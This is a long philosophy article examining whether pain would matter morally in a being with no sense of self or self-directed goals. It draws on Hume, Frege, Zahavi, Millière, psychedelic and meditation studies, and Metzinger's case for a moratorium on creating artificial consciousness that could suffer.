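# Does sentience matter morally without a self or self-directed goals?

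## What exactly is being asked?

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. Many moral philosophers hold that this capacity is what makes a being matter morally. They argue mostly from examples of people and familiar animals, which have other mental capacities too. A dog with a broken leg is in pain, but it also recognises its owner, expects things, and wants to get away from whatever is hurting it. A person with a broken leg understands that the leg is their own and worries about the coming week. The question is whether sentience would still matter morally in a being that had no self or self-directed goals.

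Suppose that a small sea animal is in pain. It remembers nothing, not even the second before, and it plans and hopes for nothing. It has no idea that it exists or that it is the one in pain. Then the pain stops. Did anything bad happen? If so, was it bad for the animal, or simply bad, as some people think the loss of a great painting would be bad even if nobody ever missed it? How bad was it compared with the same pain in a person? Whether any real animal fits this description is a separate question. In *Suffering and Moral Status*, McMahan (2021) discusses very similar beings, called "unconnected individuals", and notes that the argument requires only that such beings could exist.

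Philosophers answer these questions differently, and some of the disagreement is only about words.

### Consciousness, sentience and valence

A being is conscious if it has any experience at all, so that there is something it is like to be that being. Seeing a patch of blue or hearing a hum is enough. This kind of consciousness, which philosophers often call "phenomenal consciousness", does not require intelligence or self-awareness. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher Chalmers lists several varieties: sensory experience, the experience of thinking and of acting, and what he calls affective consciousness, which includes pleasure, pain, happiness and sorrow.

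Affective experiences have valence, meaning that they feel good or bad. A toothache has negative valence, and a warm bath usually has positive valence. The sight of a grey wall seems to have little or no valence. Sentience is the capacity to have conscious experiences, at least some of which can feel good or bad.

Not everyone uses "sentience" this way. Chalmers distinguishes a broad use, meaning consciousness of any kind, from a narrower one, meaning affective consciousness. He finds both in a passage by Richard Ryder, the animal rights activist who introduced the term "sentientism". Ryder treats "conscious" and "sentient" as equivalent, then describes pain and pleasure as the two poles of consciousness. A third use covers mere responsiveness to stimuli, with or without experience. This sense is a poor guide to ethics, because a robot that steers towards light might count as sentient. Butlin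 and Lappas (2025) adopt the affective sense in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* and describe it as increasingly standard.

The ambiguity carries over to sentientism, the view that all and only sentient beings have moral status. A creature that sees but never feels good or bad has moral status on one reading but not on the other. Sentientism also combines two claims, that all sentient beings have moral status and that only they do, and someone can accept one without the other. The sea animal tests the first claim, because the question there is whether feeling is enough by itself. A creature that thinks and acts but never feels good or bad tests whether feeling is needed at all.

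### Three things called a perspective

People often say that sentient beings matter because they have a perspective, or point of view. This may mean any of three things.

Having a perspective may mean only that experience feels like something to the being. The sea animal has a perspective in this sense, because it is in pain and pain is an experience.

They may mean that the being has a sense of self, so that it experiences itself as someone or experiences a state as its own. A person with a toothache ordinarily feels the pain as hers, without having to work out whose it is. The sea animal has no such sense of self.

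Or they may mean a practical standpoint, from which the being wants some things and avoids others. A bird building a nest has one, even if it has little idea of itself. Something with no experience might have one too. Chalmers grants, for the sake of argument, that a philosophical zombie (an imagined being as much like a human as possible but with no consciousness) could have desires that involve no feeling.

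The claim that the sea animal has no perspective is false if "perspective" means experience and true if it means a sense of self. If it means a practical standpoint, the answer is unclear. The animal makes no plans, but it feels pain, and perhaps for something to hurt is simply for the animal to be against it. McMahan describes the pain of his unconnected individuals as aversive but also says they have no desires. Whether these descriptions are consistent is one of the harder problems in this subject.

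Authors also differ on whether consciousness alone provides a point of view from which things can matter. Chalmers is tempted to say that it does. He makes a suggestion he calls speculative, that any experience acquaints a being with something, and that things have to be something to a being before they can be valuable for it. Mogensen (2025) argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that feelings are also necessary. He relies on the popular idea that what is good for someone cannot leave them cold, and he argues that everything leaves a being cold if it has no feelings. A creature that only ever saw brightness might have a very small stake in the world on Chalmers's suggestion, but would have none on Mogensen's view.

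### Goals about oneself and goals about the world

An observer-centred goal refers to the one who has it, for example, that I survive, that my pain stops, or that I become rich. Other goals concern the world at large. Someone may want the forest to survive, or people to reach other planets, without wanting any place for herself in the result. The nearest established term for "observer-centred" is *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". Feit and Capone (2013), in *The Problem of De Se Attitudes*, explain *de se* attitudes as those that people express with "I" and other first-person pronouns. If Smith says "I am hungry", she expresses a belief about how she herself is.

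The classic treatment is by Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, whose examples of *de se* desire include wanting to be healthy, wealthy and wise, and wanting to visit Swindon. Lewis argues that these desires differ from ordinary wishes about the world that happen to mention the person who has them. A case he borrows from the philosopher John Perry helps to show why. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, reads a biography of himself without knowing that it is about him. He might come to hope, as a sympathetic reader, that this Lingens gets home safely. That hope is about the world, and it concerns him only because he happens to be Lingens. His wish to get out of the library himself is different, and he would have it even if he had never opened the book.

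Lewis makes the point more sharply with two gods. Both know everything about which possible world they live in, and both want it to be exactly as it is. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and neither much cares. Suppose one of them starts wanting to be the god who throws manna. He wants more than he did before, but the new desire isn't for a further fact about the world, since he already wanted all of those facts to be as they are. So no list of wishes about how the world should go amounts to a wish about oneself, and a being could in principle have many goals but no observer-centred ones.

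(A complication for anyone who goes on to read the paper: Lewis ends up treating every desire as a desire to have some property, so that a crusader who wants a world without avoidable misery wants to be an inhabitant of such a world. In his wide sense all desires are *de se*. Observer-centred goals are the ones that a wish about the world cannot replace.)

Wanting a pain to stop may already be a goal about oneself, as an example from Lewis suggests. He is waiting for a spell of graduate admissions work to be over. The fact that the work ends on a certain Wednesday does not satisfy him, because that was already true on the days when he was miserable. He wants to be at a time after it ends. Lewis thinks that wants of this kind belong to a person at a moment and not to the person's whole life. If he is right, wanting this pain to be over is an observer-centred goal, though a thin one, and a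 creature could have it without any notion of a future or of being someone. A creature with no goals about itself would then have to lack this want as well as plans.

Observer-centred goals are also not the same as selfish ones. Barrett's *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem* distinguishes the object of a desire from its target, the one for whose sake a person has it. A parent who wants a child to win an award can want it for the child's sake or for the parent's own. Someone who wants to be the one to give her brother a kidney has a goal about herself, but she may have it entirely for his sake.

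### Being bad, being bad for someone, and moral status

Something has intrinsic value if it is good or bad in itself, not only because of its effects. Something is good for a being if it makes things go better for that being. A welfare subject is a being for whom things can go better or worse. Having intrinsic value is different from being good for a being. Someone could think a canyon's existence is good in itself without thinking it is good for the canyon, or for anyone.

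Moral status is a different notion. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an entity as having moral status if and only if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. A being with moral status is called a moral patient. Butlin and Lappas contrast moral patients with a person's wheelchair, which matters only derivatively, because of what it does for the person. Their second contrast, with landscapes and works of art, is less clear. These may matter in their own right, but they have no interests, so it is hard to see how anyone could protect them for their own sake.

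Several steps separate the claim that the sea animal's pain is bad from the claim that the animal has moral status. The first claim is only about the pain. A further claim is that the pain is bad for the animal, which would make the animal a welfare subject, and McMahan says only that this is arguably so. A third is that there is a reason to stop the pain for the animal's own sake. Someone can accept all three and still deny that the animal itself matters in a way that would give a reason not to kill it painlessly and replace it with an exact duplicate. That is roughly McMahan's position. He reserves "moral status" for beings that matter in themselves and gives the others what he calls "moral standing", so when he denies moral status to an unconnected individual, he is not dismissing its pain. Most writers don't make this distinction, and Mogensen uses the two terms interchangeably.

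The size of the gap depends partly on what moral status involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a utilitarian approach from a non-utilitarian one. For utilitarians, a being counts morally when its interests, such as the intensity and duration of its pain, are included in the sum that determines which action is best. If the animal's pain is bad for it and is included in the sum, little remains to be settled. On the non-utilitarian approach, moral status gives others reasons to act for the being's sake. These reasons can conflict with the best overall result, and someone who ignores them without justification wrongs the being. Establishing that an animal has this kind of status takes more than showing that its pain is bad for it. Some non-utilitarians add that moral status comes in degrees, with ordinary adult humans at the top.

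We also can't infer from a being's moral status that it ever feels pain, because something other than feeling might confer that status.

### Five cases

The table compares the sea animal with four other beings. All except the human are hypothetical, and their "yes" and "no" entries are assumptions.

| Case | Any experience | Feels good or bad | Sense of self | Goals about itself | Other goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
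| Ordinary human | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Being that only feels (the sea animal) | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Being that only sees a colour | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Emotionless thinker | yes | no | yes | possibly | yes |
| Unconscious agent | no | no | no | possibly | yes |

The colour-seer and the emotionless thinker are versions of what philosophers call "blobs" and "philosophical Vulcans". The thinker's entry is "possibly" because Chalmers allows that his Vulcans may act from self-interest as well as from a wish to advance science or help others. The unconscious agent has no sense of self because a sense of self is a kind of experience. It could still monitor its own battery and act to recharge it, and whether that amounts to a goal about itself depends on what a goal is. The most doubtful entry is the "no" for the sea animal's goals about itself, because its pain may come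 with a desire for the pain to stop.

A being might also feel pleasure and pain but have no goals about itself, wanting only that a forest survive.

### The main answers

The positions below are not all rivals, and some philosophers hold more than one of them.

- Feeling is enough for moral status, whether or not the being has a sense of self or any goals.
- The pain is bad and there is reason to stop it, but the being that has it does not matter in itself.
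- The pain is bad without being bad for anyone, because there is nobody there for it to be bad for.
- The sea animal is impossible as described, because pain requires someone whose pain it is, or at least a desire that it stop.
- Only self-aware or rational beings have moral status, so the sea animal has none.
- Feeling is not needed, because conscious thought, or perhaps any consciousness at all, is enough.
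- A being that governs its own life by reasons can have moral status even if nothing is good or bad for it.

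## Can there be experience without a self?

The sea animal is in pain but has no idea that it is the one in pain. Some philosophers would say this is impossible, because there is no experience without a self. They may mean that every experience has a subject, someone or something that has it, which is a claim about what exists. Or they may mean that every experience includes a sense of self, which is a claim about how experience feels. Neither claim follows from the other. An experience could have a subject without including a sense of self, just as a photograph needs a camera but rarely shows one. And a being could have a vivid sense of self that was an illusion.

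### Does every experience have an owner?

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume looked for himself in his own experience and found only particular perceptions, such as heat, cold, pain or pleasure. He concluded that a person is only a bundle of perceptions. He also thought that perceptions could exist separately, with nothing to support them. If he was right, the sea animal's pain does not need a self to feel it, and the animal's mind at that moment consists of that single perception.

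Hume's failure to find a self among his experiences doesn't show that they had no subject, because a subject may not be the kind of thing that appears among its own experiences. In *Radical disruptions of self-consciousness*, Millière and Metzinger (2020) add that the effort of looking inward may itself produce a sense of being someone who is looking. They compare this to a refrigerator light, which is on whenever anyone opens the door to check. If they are right, Hume may have missed a sense of self that his own search was producing. But people who always find a sense of self when they look also can't conclude that it is there when they aren't looking.

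The eighteenth-century physicist Georg Lichtenberg made a related point about Descartes's "I think". He suggested that we should say "it thinks", just as we say "there is lightning" without supposing that someone is doing it. Someone could likewise describe the sea animal's pain as something that is happening, without saying that anyone has it. Lichtenberg's remark shows that Descartes needed a further argument to get from thinking to a thinker, but it doesn't show that there is no thinker.

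The logician Gottlob Frege took the opposite view a little over a century ago, finding it absurd that a pain or a wish could exist without a bearer. He held that a meadow is there whether or not anyone looks at it, but an impression of green exists only because someone has it. His view is hard to resist in the case of pain, because for a pain to exist is for it to hurt, and it is hard to see how it could hurt without hurting anyone or anything. Still, a follower of Hume can accept that every pain hurts but deny that this requires anything beyond the pain itself, and Frege's sense of absurdity doesn't refute that reply.

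The contemporary philosopher Sam Coleman separates a quality from the experience of it, which Frege treats together. On Coleman's view, qualities like the redness of a red sensation can exist in matter without anyone being aware of them, and a subject comes about when a system becomes aware of such qualities. If the same is true of pain, its quality could exist where nobody feels it. But a quality that nobody experiences is not an experience, so Coleman's view would not give us suffering without a subject. A being that contained such a quality without feeling it would not be sentient.

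### Experience "for me"

Zahavi (2018), in *Consciousness, Self-consciousness, Selfhood*, defends a version of the claim about how experience feels. He begins by distinguishing conscious from unconscious mental states. When a state is conscious, the one who has it is aware of it as it happens, without reflection or inference, and in a way that nobody else can be. Feeling sick, for instance, is different from watching somebody else look sick. Zahavi calls this feature the "first-personal givenness" of experience, or its "for-me-ness". In work with Uriah Kriegel, he explains it through tastes. Lemon and mint taste different, but both experiences have for-me-ness because each taste is present to the person tasting it.

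Zahavi holds that this feature is a minimal self. It is neither an owner separate from the experience nor an extra ingredient that a careful observer might detect, so Hume's failure to find a self is no objection to this view.

Marie Guillot, one of Zahavi's critics, distinguishes being aware of an experience, being aware of oneself, and being aware of the experience as one's own. A person with a toothache might be aware of the ache without being aware of herself or of the ache as hers. Zahavi agrees that the first kind of awareness can occur without the other two. He thinks all three occur together only rarely, when we reflect. So he doesn't claim that every experience includes the kind of sense of self that the sea animal lacks. On his view, the animal has a minimal self just by being in pain. Zahavi also concedes that much of his disagreement with people who deny the self, including some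 Buddhist philosophers, is about words.

An argument from Galen Strawson, which Zahavi cites, might support a stronger conclusion. Awareness is a property of a subject, and to be aware of a property of something is to be aware of that thing. So anyone who is aware of her own awareness is aware of its subject, herself. But this shows at most that she is aware of someone who is in fact herself, whether or not she recognizes it. Lingens the amnesiac was also aware of himself in this way when he read his own biography without realizing it was about him.

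### Six ways to be conscious of oneself

Arguments about the sense of self often aren't resolved because people mean different things by it. In *The varieties of selflessness*, Millière (2020) distinguishes six meanings, and for each he looks for a conscious state that lacks a sense of self in that meaning.

- Thinking of oneself as oneself. Millière asks his readers to solve a short equation and then say whether they thought about themselves while doing it. He expects everyone to say no. Dreamers may go without such thoughts for longer: in an analysis of 500 dreams, only a fifth of the reports mentioned thinking of any kind.
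- Being conscious of one's location as one's own. A deafblind woman described losing all sense of being present in any environment when she lies in the bath. People in flotation tanks, which block out most sights, sounds and touch, say similar things. One of them said that "there was only me", which suggests that a person can lose a sense of place and keep a sense of self.
- Experiencing one's body as one's own. Patients with a delusion called somatoparaphrenia insist that one of their limbs belongs to someone else. Some dreamers have no body in the dream at all and describe themselves as a moving point.
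- Experiencing one's bodily actions as one's own. A reflex or a twitch doesn't feel like something one does, and a completely paralysed person makes no movements to experience.
- Experiencing one's mental states as one's own. Patients with depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves, sometimes disown what they feel. One reported pains in the chest that seemed to belong to somebody else.
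- Experiencing one's mental actions as one's own. Thoughts often arrive uninvited, and a wandering mind may drift for some time before its owner notices.

The chest pains matter most here because they are an example of pain that doesn't feel like one's own, but the example isn't clear. Millière notes that such patients may have an added feeling of strangeness rather than lack something other people have. Alexandre Billon and Kriegel suggest that the disowned states may not be conscious. A patient can report a state that doesn't feel like anything, because information about it is still available for speech. The patient with the chest pains also said "I feel pains", so the patient still had the idea of being someone.

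Millière doesn't assume that all six features exist. Some philosophers deny that there is any special feeling of owning one's thoughts, for example, and if they are right, every experience lacks it. He concludes only that consciousness doesn't require any particular one of the six. It might still require at least one of them. The dreamer without a body may be thinking about herself, and the mathematician who has forgotten herself still feels her hand on the pencil. To rule out the possibility that consciousness requires at least one, Millière needs a conscious state in which all six are missing together.

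### Can all six go missing together?

The most striking reports come from people who have taken psychedelic drugs. Millière concentrates on 5-MeO-DMT, a short-acting psychedelic. Users on Erowid, an online collection of drug experiences, describe having no thoughts, body, location or control. One wrote that there was "nothing to separate me from the sensation". Alan Davis and colleagues surveyed 515 users online, and 95% reported losing their usual sense of space and 88% their usual awareness of where they were.

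The survey figures cover only space. For the other features, Millière relies on anecdotes that people chose to write down, and different people mention different losses. He thinks it implausible, given the reports, that the features vanish one after another so that at least one is always present. He may be right, but few of the accounts are detailed enough to tell.

Some of these experiences felt very good or very bad, as Letheby (2020) points out in *Being for no-one*. One user lost every sense and all thought but described infinite bliss, while the writer Michael Pollan wrote that his terror continued after his "I" had gone. These reports bear directly on the sea animal, because they describe strong feelings in people who say they had no sense of being anyone. (Whether such terror would be suffering is a further question, since Metzinger thinks that suffering requires experiencing a state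 as one's own.) Letheby considers whether the drug might simply have made these people unconscious for a while. He replies that they describe the episodes as intense and memorable, which is not how people describe a blank. But Pollan's case is less clear-cut than Letheby suggests, because Pollan also reports wondering whether this was what death felt like, and it is hard to wonder that without some idea of oneself.

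*Experience without self* (Lindström, 2023) gives a more careful picture, based on interviews with fifteen people about episodes in which their sense of self had changed dramatically, through meditation, drugs or other means. Twelve gave enough detail for analysis, and ten of those met Lindström's criteria for a self-transcendent experience. All ten had lost the sense of being a continuing person and of owning a body. Only one, who had smoked 5-MeO-DMT, had lost every aspect of self that Lindström asked about. This person described fear with nobody there to have it, as though someone had cut the fear out with a laser and disconnected everything else.

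Ten volunteers are too few to show how common such experiences are. But the interviews suggest that when people say their self disappeared, they usually mean that part of it did. This is a reason to be cautious with short written reports, because nobody asked the people who wrote them what remained of the self.

Meditators describe similar states, often without drugs. Alex Gamma and Thomas Metzinger (2021) surveyed meditators about "pure awareness", an experience of being conscious with little or nothing else going on. Their online questionnaire had 92 questions, and 1,403 of the 3,627 responses were usable. A statistical analysis sorted the answers into twelve groups, which together accounted for 44% of the variation. They named one group "Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness". The survey shows that many meditators recognise such descriptions and that the experience has several partly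 separate features. It can't show that a sense of self was entirely absent, because respondents were describing remembered experiences in the researchers' terms, and many belonged to traditions that teach people to expect such states.

Lindström also interviewed 32 people, 28 of them meditators, about their ordinary sense of self. The feeling of being an observer who receives experiences was strongest in people with a moderate degree of selflessness and weak or absent at both ends of the range. People at the low end often didn't recognise the description at all, though they otherwise had an ordinary sense of self. This may be because meditation first teaches people to notice an observer, or even to create one, and some of them later lose it. If so, the sense of being the one who receives experiences may not be as basic to the mind as it seems to people who have it. However, Lindström compared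 different people rather than following the same people over time.

Brain imaging has not settled much. Letheby points to studies in which reports of losing the self under psychedelics went with changes in the default mode network, a group of brain regions that is active when people think about themselves. He takes this as evidence that people aren't just making the experience up. But the studies that Lindström reviews conflict. Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues found a link between default mode activity and reports of ego dissolution under LSD. Felix Müller and colleagues found large changes across ten networks, but none that correlated with the loss of self. Two groups that studied meditators located the sense of being an observer in different places, one towards the back of the default mode network and the other at the front. In Lindström's own scans of 28 of the interviewees, connections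 within the network at rest were stronger in people with very firm or very weak boundaries between self and world than in people whose boundaries were in between. So a quieter or less connected network is not a reliable sign that someone has lost a sense of self, and no scan can yet confirm that it has gone completely.

A third possible example comes from sleep. In some laboratory studies, up to a third of the reports people give on waking are of "white dreams", in which the sleeper feels that she was dreaming but can't say about what. Most researchers assume that she has forgotten the dream, but others suggest that some of these sleepers were conscious without any images, thoughts or bodily feelings. Some lucid dreamers, who know that they are asleep, describe an empty void without any sense of "me". Nobody had studied these episodes systematically in a laboratory when Millière wrote, and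 he treats them as his most tentative examples.

### Could "for-me-ness" survive?

Zahavi might accept all of these reports but say that for-me-ness was still there. Letheby answers with a dilemma: either for-me-ness affects how an experience feels, or it doesn't.

If for-me-ness is something more than consciousness, an experience should be able to lack it. Pollan's is a strong candidate, since he wrote that no "point of reference" remained. If Zahavi insists that for-me-ness was present anyway, it is unclear what report could count against his view, and "for-me-ness" would be just another word for consciousness.

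If it makes no such difference, then it is only the fact that an experience happens in one being and not in another, and is available to that being in a special way. Letheby accepts this fact, at least in the sense that an experience occurs in a particular brain and can directly influence that brain's memory and speech. But that fact has no bearing on whether every experience includes a feeling of self. Letheby responds to the nausea example by saying that feeling sick and watching someone else be sick are different experiences. We can explain the contrast without adding a feeling of "for me" to the nausea.

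The second half of the dilemma seems right, but the first is less secure. Pollan denies that anyone was having the experience, which sounds like the loss of what Guillot calls awareness of oneself, and Zahavi already agrees that this awareness can be absent. He could say that the terror was still present to Pollan in the way that any conscious terror must be. But then, as Letheby points out, for-me-ness becomes very hard to tell apart from consciousness itself. The dispute makes little difference for the sea animal, because even if for-me-ness is part of all consciousness, the animal would have it and still needn't feel that it is anyone.

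### Who was there to remember it?

One objection to all these reports is that if nobody was present during the experience, nobody could remember it. Metzinger once argued that such reports contain a performative self-contradiction, because the speaker denies something that the act of reporting presupposes. Rocco Gennaro has similarly argued that people couldn't later describe these episodes unless they had experienced them as their own.

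According to Fink (2020), in *Look who's talking!*, this objection assumes that each person has only one mechanism for referring to herself, and that she feels like someone whenever it is working. On these assumptions, if she stops feeling like someone, the mechanism must have stopped. But she needs that mechanism to remember the episode as something that happened to her. So if she has a first-person memory of it, her sense of self had not really gone.

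Millière replies that "there was no me" needn't mean that the speaker didn't exist. A meditator who says "there was no time" means that she had no experience of time passing, not that the session took no time. Likewise, the drug user means that a certain feeling was missing. The word "I" in the report, which several users apologise for using, is no evidence against this, because it is how people talk about their past.

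He then separates the original experience, the memory of it, and the later judgement that puts the memory into words. A sense of self might enter at either of the later stages. People partly reconstruct events when they remember them, and someone who knows that an episode happened to her may put herself into the memory. She would then misremember the experience as including a sense of self, but she wouldn't have invented the episode.

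Fink thinks that this concedes too much. He imagines seeing a photograph of himself as a small child in his uncle's arms. Years later, he might forget that he learned of the scene from the photograph and seem to remember it. He could not tell from the memory that he had added himself to it. Likewise, if people add a self to their memories of selfless episodes, no one can distinguish those memories from accurate memories of episodes that did involve a self. And if people have changed this part of a memory, it is unclear why we should trust the rest.

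Fink suggests that the sense of self doesn't vanish in these episodes but expands until it takes in everything. Nothing is left to count as "other", so people lose the contrast that gives the word "self" its use. Someone looking at the veins of a leaf during such an episode might search for her familiar boundaries, fail to find them, and conclude that her self had gone. Letheby finds this hard to reconcile with Pollan's statement that there was no longer a thinker, though he admits that it is hard to choose between the two readings. Fink himself points out that his account predicts that trained meditators, who watch their attention closely, should mostly report expansion, yet descriptions of the self dissolving seem to be more common in Buddhist writings.

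Millière is more convincing on whether the reports make sense. They are contradictory only if losing the feeling of self also removes every way of referring to oneself, and there is no obvious reason to believe that. People think and talk about themselves in several ways, and some of the processes involved might continue, or leave a usable trace, without any feeling of being someone. However, Fink is right that memory alone can't show that the self was completely absent, so the reports make total selflessness plausible but fall well short of proving it.

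In any case, the objection applies only to beings that report their experiences. A creature that never had a sense of self couldn't notice losing it or describe what that was like. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagines a spherical underwater creature that perceives the world but doesn't represent itself at all, and he finds nothing incoherent in the idea. The sea animal remembers nothing, so it couldn't report its pain afterward, whether or not the pain had seemed to belong to someone.

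### A missing feeling is not a missing subject

Even if the drug users are right that their sense of self disappeared completely, Millière thinks nothing in his evidence suggests that their experiences had no subject. Frege's principle is about what has an experience, and a being can have an experience without being conscious of itself as having it. So a state that is selfless in Millière's sense can still have a subject.

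Letheby goes further and denies that experiences happen to a subject. He thinks our brains represent such a subject because this helps them predict and control things, but that it doesn't exist. Many people find an experience without a subject inconceivable. Letheby replies that this may only reflect how human experience is usually put together, since some people have apparently had experiences in which no subject seemed to be there. That is a fair reply to anyone who relies on what we can imagine, and it gives us less reason to trust Frege's sense of absurdity. But it gives us no reason to think Frege was wrong, because an experience could have a subject that doesn't appear in it.

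The gap between them may also be smaller than it looks. Letheby accepts that experiences happen in organisms but denies that there is a further entity, distinct from the experiences, that has them. Someone who thinks a living animal can be the subject of its experiences doesn't need that further entity. On that view, Pollan was the subject of his terror because it occurred in him, the same living person who later wrote about it, and the sea animal is the subject of its pain even though it has no sense of self.

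## Does suffering need a self that owns it?

In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) argues that a being can feel pain without suffering. He holds that a being suffers only if it experiences a bad state as its own, which a being with no sense of self can't do. He concludes that engineers should not build artificial selves, even very simple ones.

### The four conditions

Metzinger thinks an organism may have a conscious model of itself as a whole, including its body, its feelings and what it is doing. The organism uses this "phenomenal self-model" to control its behaviour and to keep track of whether it is intact. He thinks the organism feels like someone because it has this model and doesn't recognise it as a model, and that a self is not a thing inside the organism.

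Metzinger gives four conditions that any being must meet in order to suffer:

- **Consciousness.** People in a coma or in dreamless sleep don't suffer, and neither would a zombie.
- **A conscious self-model.** The being must be able to experience a state as its own.
- **Negative valence.** A state that represents something as bad must become part of the self-model. The being needn't understand what it wants, as long as it wants the experience to end.
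- **Transparency.** The being can't experience its model as a model. Metzinger compares this to always looking through a window and never at it.

Transparency is the least familiar of these. In *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering* (2020), the computer scientist Aman Agarwal and the psychologist Shimon Edelman illustrate it with dreams. An ordinary dreamer doesn't realise she is dreaming, so she takes her dream self to be real, whereas a lucid dreamer knows that it isn't. Pain when awake is like the ordinary dream. A person may doubt on reflection that her pain is what it seems, but it still feels real and feels like hers. Metzinger predicts that if people could experience the whole of their self-model as a model, they would stop feeling that they were anyone. They would still be aware that some desires were frustrated, but they wouldn't experience those desires as their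 own.

Metzinger thinks a being suffers when it wants a bad state to end but can't distance itself from that state, because it experiences the state as its own. Only then, he thinks, is the being harmed "in a way that matters to itself". On his view, a conscious being without a self-model might contain a bad state, but it could not experience that state as happening to it. He supports this with his survey of meditators. But even if the survey shows that consciousness can occur without ownership, it doesn't show that a bad experience must be owned to be suffering.

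Metzinger presents the conditions as necessary but not sufficient. He thinks we can easily imagine self-conscious beings who never suffer, and he accepts that the list may be incomplete.

### From the conditions to a ban

Metzinger accepts sentientism and assumes that reducing suffering is more important than increasing happiness. Evolution has already produced an enormous amount of suffering, and he fears that conscious machines could produce another enormous amount, perhaps a larger one, because they might far outnumber people. Nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals, so nobody can calculate the risk. He thinks it is wrong to take an incalculable risk of this size. He therefore calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. Better knowledge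 might justify ending the ban early or extending it.

In this argument, the four conditions identify what is most dangerous. Metzinger would give moral consideration to any system that meets all four, since they might be sufficient for suffering. He draws a red line at artificial selves because a system that can own its states has the central ingredient of suffering and could come to own any bad state that later arises in it.

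The ban covers more than the red line because it includes research on conscious machines without a self, which couldn't suffer if Metzinger is right about the conditions. This is a reasonable precaution, because nobody could currently be sure that a conscious machine had no self. But he applies caution unevenly. He would protect beings that meet the four conditions because those conditions might be enough for suffering, but he doesn't worry in the same way that one of the four might be unnecessary. If there is a fair chance that pain without a self is suffering, the same caution should lead us to protect conscious beings that have no self-model, including the sea animal.

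*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) rejects the ban as Metzinger formulates it and traces his argument to a category error. It presents him as claiming that conscious machines would bring an explosion of human-like suffering, but he argues only that they might bring an explosion of suffering, which he stresses could be very unlike ours.

### Pain without suffering

Someone can be in pain without seeming to suffer, though people often use "pain" and "suffering" for the same thing. Fink (2011) argues in *Independence and Connections of Pain and Suffering* that the sensation of pain and its unpleasantness can each occur without the other. An itch is unpleasant but usually isn't a pain. His example of pain that isn't unpleasant is pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but aren't bothered by it. One patient let doctors prick and pinch all four of his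 limbs, and sometimes laughed while they did it. Patients like him can tell a prick from a burn and rate how intense each one is, which they couldn't do if they felt nothing.

The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant experience. One could defend this definition by saying that every pain has some degree of unpleasantness, and that in asymbolia the degree is zero. Fink objects that this would let us treat any feature as part of the nature of pain and say that its value was zero whenever it was missing. He also warns against treating a feature as essential because it has always been there. His example is chocolate, which had always been sweet in his experience until he tried a bar that was 99% cocoa.

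These cases separate the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness, but Metzinger needs to separate experiences that feel bad from suffering. The asymbolia patients don't support his distinction, because they have self-models, like other people, but have lost the unpleasantness of pain. The sea animal's pain does feel bad, but the animal has no self.

Another of Fink's cases comes closer. A surgeon visited a woman some years after performing a lobotomy on her to treat extreme cramps. Over tea, she cheerfully told him that the pain was still there, and still agonising, but that she didn't mind it. If she meant this literally, she still had a terrible feeling but had stopped identifying with it, which is roughly what Metzinger describes. But she may have meant only that the sensation was as strong as ever, which would make her case like the others, and we can't tell from one remark which she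 meant.

### A machine that doesn't identify with its self-model

Agarwal and Edelman expect companies to build conscious machines if consciousness makes machines more effective, whatever the ethical objections. So they look for a design that keeps the benefits of consciousness without the suffering. They think a machine without a self-model would be of little use, because it has to perceive itself as one thing among others. It also needs valence, so that it prefers success to failure. Removing transparency might be possible, but the machine would then be constantly aware of its own processing, which would probably slow it down.

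Their solution is to change what the machine takes itself to be. Metzinger uses the term "unit of identification" for whatever leads a being to report "I am this". In people, it is usually the body, the emotions or the effort of thinking. Agarwal and Edelman would have the machine identify with bare awareness instead, as some advanced meditators are said to do. Its designers would build in a constant signal, like the one from the brainstem system that wakes the brain, and train the machine to attend to it. The machine would still have a self-model and bad states, and both would still guide its behaviour in the background, but it wouldn't experience the bad states as happening to it.

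They also consider changing the self-model. Many learning systems have one part that chooses actions and another that scores them. A machine that identified only with the part that acts would have bad scores inflicted on it. They suggest it might suffer less if it identified with both parts. Alternatively, the machine could switch on its self-model only for difficult decisions and do routine work without one.

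Metzinger thinks that identifying with bare awareness may be a workable way to prevent suffering. But a machine that did this would still have conscious states with negative valence. Agarwal and Edelman quote the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who holds that pain is bad "period, and not just for the sufferer", but then set the ethics aside and ask only how suffering seems to the one who suffers. Yet whether their design would succeed depends on the ethics. If bad feelings are bad even when nobody experiences them as their own, the machine might be no better off. Nagel's remark doesn't settle this. He means that a pain is no less bad for being yours rather than mine, and someone could agree with that but doubt that a pain would be as bad if it didn't feel like anybody's.

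Edelman (2022) later changed his mind about the proposal, though for different reasons, in *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI*. He points out that breathing stays in the background only while it is going well. When someone starts to suffocate, panic about air fills their mind, because the automatic system has failed and they have to act. A machine might likewise be unable to stay detached from a bad state in an emergency, when that state is most useful. Edelman also argues that to learn, a system must work out which of its parts deserve credit or blame, and that it does this in its self-model. He doubts that a machine could learn well from mistakes it treated as "nobody's fault". He now thinks it may be impossible to keep the benefits of consciousness without the suffering, and that this justifies Metzinger's ban.

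Most of this is about whether selfless machines would be useful. If Edelman is right, companies won't want to build them, but it doesn't follow that they would suffer. His point about learning is also open to doubt, because computer programs already trace errors to the parts responsible and, as far as anyone knows, they don't feel that they are to blame. The suffocation example is more troubling for the original proposal, because it suggests that very bad feelings may force a being to identify with them. But a suffocating person already has a self-model, so we can't infer from her panic what would happen in a creature that never had one.

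### Metzinger's position in 2025

In *Applied ethics*, Metzinger (2025) keeps the central idea that conscious systems can suffer when their preferences are thwarted, and that the resulting bad states become their own because they can't recognise their self-model as a model. He repeats that not all conscious systems can suffer.

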